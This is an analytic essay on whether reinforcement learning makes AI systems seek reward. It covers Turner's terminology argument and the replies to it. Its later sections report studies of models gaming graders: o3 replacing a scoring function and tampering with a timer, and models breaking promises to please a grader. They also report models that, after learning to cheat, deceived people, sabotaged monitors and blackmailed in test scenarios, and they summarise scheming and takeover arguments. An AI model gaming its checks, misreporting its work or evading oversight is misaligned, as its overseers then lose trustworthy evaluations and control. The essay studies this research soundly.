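Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, defended the textbooks that Turner had quoted. In one of them, "the agent's job" is to find a policy that maximizes a long-run measure of reinforcement. Filan took "the agent" to mean the learning algorithm, which finds behavior that scores well on a reward function that a person designs to encourage good behavior. Turner took it to mean the trained agent, and read the sentence as a claim about what that agent tries to do. Because the word "agent" permits both readings, it probably contributed to the confusion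 that Turner blamed on "reward".

### Whether training favors policies that aim at reward

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made a more substantial objection. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so he would expect training to favor the reward-seeking policy over time.

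A model that predicts what graders will prefer can have a small advantage over one that aims at accuracy. Suppose graders compare answers to 100 questions and prefer the accurate answer 97 times and a flattering but wrong one three times. The model that aims at accuracy earns 97 points, while the model that predicts the graders' choice earns 100. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argued that a model would fall slightly short in this way if it aimed at anything other than reward itself or something very close to it.

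Steven Byrnes preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. He pointed out that an agent tries only some of its possible actions during training. If the model never gives a flattering answer, no update can reinforce flattery. Other influences on training, such as penalties that favor simpler networks, may also outweigh an advantage of three points in a hundred. Christiano replied that reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice for incomplete exploration to plausibly produce an agent that wants to complete tasks. He called this an extremely strong condition.

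Wei Dai, a computer scientist, described one way an agent could come to want reward. Suppose it receives its reward as a numerical input and has learned to be curious. It notices this number, finds that its own behavior affects it and wonders whether to try to increase it. Training would then favor any change that made the agent decide to try. Quintin Pope, who had worked out much of the essay's argument with Turner, replied that policy gradients do not look ahead. The agent would have to try increasing the number before training could reinforce the attempt. Matthew Gray, another commenter, doubted that this was much protection, since an agent that tried it even once would probably get hooked.

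Ngo added that a sufficiently capable policy will know about reward anyway, because it will know a lot about machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, and disputed only that reward would become the policy's main aim, partly because he expected an agent to acquire other aims before it understood reward. By 2025 he had accepted that this timing argument was weak for language models, which have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

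This exchange was about facts of training. Christiano's argument depends on graders sometimes making mistakes, and on a policy that can predict those mistakes and explores enough to discover the difference between good results and highly graded ones. The same facts would be in dispute if "reward" were replaced throughout with "score" or "negative cost".

### AlphaZero and the people who train agents

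Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, objected that Turner's argument did not fit programs that plan. His main example was AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Branwen compared the network to a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the program from searching to the end of the game. With enough search, the program reaches finished games, which it scores by the real rules, and any mistakes in the network's estimates no longer affect the result.

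He cited how such programs play when they are ahead. Suppose one move in Go gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point, and another an 80% chance of winning by 30 points. Only winning earns reward, so the program picks the first move and gives up territory that a person might have defended. A program that had merely learned to value territory, because it usually goes with winning, would pick the second.

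Turner replied that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without search, so most of its skill comes from the trained network. A network trained on reward might value something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

Branwen and Turner were partly using "reward" for different things. Branwen meant the specified objective, the rule that scores finished games, which AlphaZero can apply to any position it simulates. Turner meant the training signal. A program can search effectively for winning positions without doing anything to raise a stored number. Cohen had already remarked that AlphaZero might be better described as optimal control. In that vocabulary, Branwen's claim would be that the search minimizes the cost it was given.

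Beren Millidge, another researcher, commented on Turner's 2024 essay that a model-free policy "maximizes reward" only in the way that a language model "minimizes" its prediction error. Neither reasons about the quantity, but training has given each rules of thumb that tend to improve it. A planner can optimize the quantity directly. Millidge expected future AI systems to plan more, and he thought most of the danger lay in planning. The comparison with language models also provides a rough check on Turner's complaint about vocabulary. Few people worry that a language model will break into its computer to reduce its prediction error, perhaps because "error" sounds less attractive than "reward". But a model that only predicts the next word also has fewer ways to act on such an aim.

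The forum writer Max H pointed out that the researchers who develop the methods do pursue reward, since they compete to build systems that earn high rewards on many tasks with little data and computing power. He thought that Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment, would produce policies closer to true maximizers than the methods in some studies of misdirected goals would, because Dreamer's developers had worked harder on maximizing reward. If he is right, the scope that Turner set in 2023 may cover a shrinking share of the field.

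### Reward as evidence

Philosophers have found the same double meaning in work on people and animals. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a living creature corresponds to the reward function. Researchers want reward to be both a simple innate signal that updates the creature's estimates and the thing the creature ultimately tries to obtain, but he argues that nothing in people fits both descriptions.

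If reward is the innate signal that food or sex triggers, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life is spent pressing a button that produces it. People usually regard such behavior as a disorder. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, it is too sophisticated to be innate. It is also hard to explain where these goals come from, because acquiring a goal looks like learning, which already needs a target.

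De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*. On his account, the mind estimates this quantity and tries to obtain as much of it as possible. Reward signals update the estimates as light on the retina updates an estimate of distance. A person who wants to be closer to a tree gains nothing from an optical illusion that makes it look closer, and a rational creature would similarly ignore a reward signal it had produced by pressing a button, because it would treat that signal as misleading. The creature can also correct an estimate by reasoning, as when someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

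The usual learning rule still works under this interpretation if the signal is right on average. Suppose a food has a basic value of 1 and gives signals that vary between 0.8 and 1.2 but average 1. Repeated small updates bring the estimate close to 1. But suppose the signal tracks sugar, and a donut with a basic value of −0.2 always gives a signal of 1. The donut's estimate also approaches 1, and it stays wrong until the person reasons about it.

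This resembles Dewey's proposal that an agent treat what it observes as evidence about its goal. It differs from Turner's account, in which reward builds the agent's values and the agent has no hidden target to estimate. Both accounts separate the signal from the target, but de Font-Reaulx notes that standard reinforcement learning uses one number for both. The same ambiguity can arise in control, since a program that learns from costs may also receive a number that both corrects it and defines its task.

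### G0034

Turner's complaint has a long history in artificial intelligence. In a 1976 article, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", Drew McDermott criticized programmers for using "wishful mnemonics". They gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", then assumed that the parts did what the names described. McDermott advised them to call a program's main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. He thought a more honest name for the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s, would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused less excitement.

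Philip Agre, who had trained in artificial intelligence at MIT, described a subtler problem in the 1990s. In his account, researchers give an ordinary word such as "planning" an exact definition inside a program, but the word keeps its everyday meaning. They can then use the definition when they write code and the everyday meaning when they explain what the program does. The exact code makes their explanation seem more authoritative, even where it goes well beyond the code.

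"Reward" fits Agre's description closely. Formally it means a number to add up, and in everyday use it means something that a creature is glad to get. "Cost", "penalty" and "agent" also have both formal and everyday meanings. Turner's replacement, "cognition-updater", is not neutral either. The example with two actions has one number and nothing that deserves to be called cognition, so the name would be wishful there. McDermott's advice, applied strictly, would give the signal a meaningless name such as G0034.

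After this substitution, "The algorithm makes actions more frequent when high G0034 follows them" is still clear and true, but "The trained agent will want G0034" now obviously needs an argument. Christiano's argument can support it, because a policy that predicts which actions will get high G0034 will tend to get more of it than a policy that simply does the task. McDermott's test removes the support a claim gets from its wording but leaves any real argument intact.

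### Looking for the word in the arguments

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner called "reward" possibly the worst name for the signal if one wants to think neutrally about whether an AI will care about it. His main example was a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Bostrom concluded that such systems have an inherent tendency toward wireheading.

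The passage does assume what Turner disputes, but the assumption is in the verb "seeks". If Bostrom had written "a system that seeks to minimize a cost signal", the same conclusion would have followed, since such a system could also do best by tampering with the signal. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes programs that gradually improve their estimates of future reward and use them to choose actions. He was thinking of agents closer to Cohen's planner than to a policy trained with REINFORCE. He may have been wrong about which methods would matter, but that is a different mistake from being misled by the pleasant connotations of "reward".

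One of the textbook quotations Turner collected fits his theory poorly. It comes from a survey that says the agent's job is to maximize a measure of "reinforcement". Skinner preferred that word because it made no claim about what an animal wants, yet Turner found the same error in the sentence. If he is right, the more careful word did not prevent the error.

In Turner's guess at how the phrase spread, control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, reinforcement learning researchers were speaking of maximizing reward by the 1990s, and Bostrom repeated it. This sequence is doubtful because Bellman was already maximizing return in 1954 and Howard was maximizing rewards in 1960. Even if the habit did come from control theory, the word "cost" already implied the idea Turner objects to, that the system tries to optimize the number. Saying "cost" instead of "reward" would have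 removed only the suggestion of pleasure.

In a reply to one of Turner's defenders, Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, recalled other reasons for the belief. In 2017 and 2018, colleagues studied ideal agents because these were easier to reason about, and some expected powerful future systems to resemble them. The most impressive programs of the time, such as AlphaGo, contained a part that searched for high-value actions. Chan said people already had the kind of explanation that the two-action example gives, since many had programmed such algorithms themselves. He thought similar phrases did cause some confusion, but the ones he named were "optimizing for", "optimized for" and "optimal for".

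Some influential texts argue explicitly for the conclusion that Turner attributes to vocabulary. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model with human ratings on many tasks. The raters make mistakes and have biases, so a model that understands this can sometimes get a better rating by deceiving them than by being honest. Cotra concludes that training would push the model toward doing whatever gets the best ratings, which she calls "playing the training game". She also argues that the model might try to seize control even if it were not motivated to maximize reward. Her argument could be wrong about how training works, but it doesn't depend on calling the ratings "reward".

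Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* says training could produce a model that seeks reward, but also a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. In a passage that Turner's 2024 essay reproduces, Carlsmith reasons that schemers can have a very wide range of goals, while other models need fairly specific goals to get high reward, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Turner and two colleagues objected that counting possibilities in this way would also show that neural networks can only memorize their training examples, because most functions that fit those examples fail on new ones. Whether or not the objection holds, Carlsmith's argument does not come from assuming that reward is pleasant, since it favors goals other than reward.

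Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers some evidence that the word did not mislead researchers, since its argument largely replaces "reward" with a term from biology. Fitness-seekers are models that pursue reward or something similar that training favors. Such a model needs only one goal in every situation, and training may reinforce a widely useful pattern more often than a narrow one. A schemer needs the same behavior plus some reasoning about why to behave that way for now. If training never uses this extra reasoning, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

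Turner's strongest evidence that the word misled researchers may be personal testimony. He says he spent thousands of hours on misdirected work because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. Ringer admits he had unconsciously assumed that models would do whatever they could to get more reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, wrote that he had made the mistake too and that replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" was one of the things that helped him. These accounts are credible, but they come from people who had already been persuaded. They also don't show how much of the mistake was due to the word and how much to a missing explanation of the algorithm, though Ringer mainly blames the missing explanation.

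Turner also worried about the effect on public policy. He describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who advises governments, presented trained policies as reward maximizers. Turner feared that people would dismiss useful training methods because of "contingent terminological choices". But Turner also says that Bengio's next slide cited Cohen's paper on agents that tamper with their reward. Bengio therefore had an argument in mind, although Cohen had made it about agents that plan.

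### Experiments on terminology

Experiments outside this dispute have found that names can change what people expect of a machine. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied whether they called a decision-making system an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program", and asked people to judge it. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it.

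The participants were laypeople, who had little besides the name to go on. A researcher who reads "reward" can look at the update rule, run the program and find out what the policy takes as input. Experts can still be misled, as Turner's own case suggests, but they have other grounds for a prediction. The terms in these studies also differ in ordinary meaning. Many computer programs are not artificial intelligence, so some of the effect could reflect reasonable guesses about what kind of system it was. "Reward" and "negative cost", by contrast, refer to the same number, so any difference in people's predictions would be easier to attribute to the words.

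## Language models that cheat their graders

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. An automatic *grader* runs tests on the code that a model writes and converts the results into a reward. Some models learn to cheat, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. A model can cheat without acting for the sake of reward, although the behavior looks like the reward-seeking that many researchers predicted. Unlike the pole balancer and the racing boat, language models learn from text about reinforcement learning, usually written in terms of reward, before they are trained with it.

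### Cheating on METR's tests

METR is a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a model from OpenAI, cheated on tests of programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also interfered with the timer, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave a perfect score.

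An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. Another possible explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks were harder.

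Unlike the program that steered the racing boat, which had no concept of a race, o3 could often state what its users wanted. After o3 had planned its trick with the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended. People who took the same tests were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

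o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, as METR points out in a footnote. METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat during training, when cheating did bring reward, and then did the same on tasks that resembled the training. A planner that cared only about reward, and knew that none was available, would have had no reason to cheat. In many runs of one task, the model even wrote code to read an answer key that did not exist. This looks more like a habit from training than a plan to get reward, although o3 may also have acted as if a grader were still rewarding it.

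*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. The studies it reviews disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR reported that the agents seemed mainly interested in how their evaluation's scorer worked.

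Rogero also includes a case without a reward. Researchers trained a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by minimizing a loss, its error on labeled examples. The program learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. So people who spoke of minimizing a loss had as much reason to expect shortcuts as people who spoke of reward.

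### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR summarizes ability with a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

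| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the model's time horizon would exceed the length of these tasks only if cheating counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

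METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

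The scorer calculates the specified objective. A model that cheats successfully satisfies that objective without doing what the people at METR intended, so they have to decide which of the two to measure. They would face the same decision if the scorer reported a cost for every failed test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably be visible too. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

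### Turner's answer to the reports of cheating

Many people asked Alex Turner whether this cheating refuted his 2022 claim that training does not produce agents that mainly value reward. He replied in an essay on his website that "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviors since researchers defined the term in 2016. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by tampering with its reward function.

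Turner says nearly all the observed cheating is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about. He again blames the word "reward". He thinks few people would have taken the cheating as evidence against him if they had always called it "specification gaming". Before he remembered the distinction himself, he had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong.

His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually led a model toward altering its own reward function. The model altered it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The distinction is less clear for o3, which did replace a scoring function. That function was part of the test, and no reward depended on it, so one could call this either an unintended solution to the task or tampering with the score.

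Turner considers a model that reasons, "To get higher reward, I should do X." The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI systems. It may want reward only as a means to something else, for example because high scores protect another goal from being trained away. Or it may value reward for its own sake, the only one of these possibilities that Turner's claim rules out.

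The model's reasoning alone cannot settle which of these is true, but its choices could help. Suppose a model has learned to rig a particular test, and that it accepts whatever researchers tell it about the grader:

| Explanation of the cheating | Researchers say the grader now penalizes rigging this test | Researchers say scores no longer affect its training or use | Choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward |
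|---|---|---|---|
| It learned a trick that scores well | Keeps rigging the test | Keeps rigging the test | Does not consistently choose reward |
| It values reward as a means | Stops | Loses interest in reward | Chooses reward only while reward serves its other goal |
| It values reward for itself | Stops | Still tries to get reward | Chooses reward |

Turner said he would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over finishing the task in more than 70% of varied cases and also tried to influence the reward signal. He predicts that nobody will find such a system, although he thinks this outcome is more likely than he did in 2022. This is partly because models are trained on many texts that describe clever AI systems as seeking reward, and may behave that way because they take themselves to be such systems.

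Turner's requirement that the system influence the signal excludes a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, even though his own definition of reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward. When he wrote the essay, he said that nobody had experimental data on this kind of behavior and that he did not know a reliable way to test for it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

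*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, tests for this behavior and provides the strongest reply to Turner. A model that aims at reward behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and measured whether the model behaved differently.

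They did this by training the model further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treat some claim as true. The model then tends to act as if it believed the claim. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a model might recognize the prompt as a test and give the answer it expected the testers to want.

Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough. A model that learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code might infer that users prefer it too, and adopt the style to please them. Each set of documents therefore gave opposite preferences to the grader and to another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained one copy of the model on a set in which the grader prefers a feature f, and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy shows the feature, then

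gap = R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, leadership prefers it).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the leadership. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero. (For the coding-style comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to change.)

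To check the method, researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the authority each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

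| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually chose what the grader would reward, even when this meant keeping a promise that the leadership wanted it to break. If it had only learned a habit of finishing tasks by any means, its rates would have been similar after both sets of documents. The 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

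The researchers also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew during o3's training. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so o3 had not simply become better at applying what it read. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and the average gap in favor of the grader on one feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

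Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's safety reports, as summarized by Højmark and colleagues, describe early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, researchers found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when it never mentioned one. When they suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training.

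In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models' reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's story. OpenAI reports that this reasoning became more common during part of o3's training, even in games. Such reasoning is weaker evidence than a change in behavior, because a model can mention a grader without acting on the thought.

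These results make it hard to argue that models only game specifications. They also support Christiano's argument that training would favor policies that predict what graders will reward. But Højmark and colleagues count seeking reward as a means to other goals as reward-seeking, so their results do not refute Turner's claim that models will not mainly value reward for its own sake. The trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The added documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured.

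### Telling a model that cheating is acceptable

A model that learns to cheat may start to misbehave in other ways. In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating, and gave them hints about how to cheat. According to Rogero, once the models had learned to cheat, they also deceived people, disrupted systems meant to monitor them and sabotaged safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

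The most reliable remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to say in the training prompt that the cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misbehavior.

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt contained hints about how to cheat. They measured wider misbehavior by averaging ten scores, eight from simulated conversations and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

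In runs with no remedy where the model learned to cheat, the average ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. In other runs, the researchers added that passing the tests was the only goal and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also cheated but misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

Nobody fully understands why this works. Rogero suggests that, with the added sentence, the model is rewarded only for following an instruction, even if a dubious one. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the network was computing when it acted. Without the sentence, that may include disregarding what people want. The same reward for the same trick can therefore have different effects, depending on the prompt.

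The remedy may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny mention that the UK's AI Security Institute separately tried it and found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Rogero notes known gaps in the protection and reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be inoculated in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then approved of cheating, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehavior scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all worse than the scores in the five ordinary runs. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four worst runs in the group of four.

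Documents that described cheaters as people who judge actions by their consequences did have the intended effect. Once the model had learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. They tested only one model, with far less text than developers use for ordinary training.

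Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried the opposite message. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded both the original model and the rule-trained models for cheating on programming tasks. This raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tests from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned the rule also learned to cheat. They still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the ones in training. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference.

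In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Training on the rules did not prevent the rewarded behavior. The models trained on the rules argued that the rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

### Swapping "reward" for "cost"

The pole balancer made the same pushes whether its designers called the failure signal a reward or a cost, because the name was not part of the program. A language model, however, reads its prompt and many descriptions of how people train AI systems. If it has learned from science fiction and research papers that AI systems crave reward, the word "reward" could affect what it does, even when the training calculation is the same.

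Inoculation prompting shows that the text a model reads during training can matter a great deal. But the technique also changes the content of the instructions, by permitting something otherwise forbidden. Replacing "reward" with "cost" and reversing the sign would leave the content unchanged. No published experiment seems to have measured how a model's cheating changes after this replacement, or after one that uses "score" or "loss" instead.

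METR's 2025 study comes closest. METR added different sentences to the prompt for one programming task, ran o3 20 times with each version and counted how often it began by planning to cheat:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

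"Do not reward hack" did better than "do not cheat", but only by two runs out of 20. METR would have needed about 290 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 80%. The phrases also differ in meaning, since "reward hacking" is a technical term for a particular kind of cheating. METR said in 2026 that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, but it did not compare names for the signal.

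A better test would use programming tasks with ten tests each and an easy way to cheat. The prompt would describe the same result in different words, including McDermott's meaningless name:

| Name in the prompt | Number when 7 of 10 tests pass | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 7 | Make it as large as possible |
| Score | 7 | Make it as large as possible |
| G0034 | 7 | Make it as large as possible |
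| Cost | 3 | Make it as small as possible |
| Loss | 3 | Make it as small as possible |
| G0034 | 3 | Make it as small as possible |

Because every task has ten tests, all six prompts set the same objective. If the model cheated more with "reward" than with the first version of "G0034", the name would be the cause. Being told to maximize or minimize would also matter if the model behaved differently with the two versions of "G0034", since they share a name.

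Testing the effect on training would take longer. Experimenters could train several copies of a model with the same grader and update rule, using "reward" in the prompts and background documents for some copies and "cost" for the others. They could then measure how strongly each copy sides with its grader, using Højmark and colleagues' method with documents that describe only what the grader "prefers". They would need several runs with each word, because Jose and Stastny's runs varied considerably even under identical conditions.

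A model trained on text about reinforcement learning might translate "cost" back into "reward", which would hide part of the effect. Experimenters could address this by repeating the test with a model trained on no text about AI, as Turner suggests for his own prediction. If "reward" increased grader-seeking only in the model trained on text about AI, the likely cause would be writing about reward-seeking machines in its training data.
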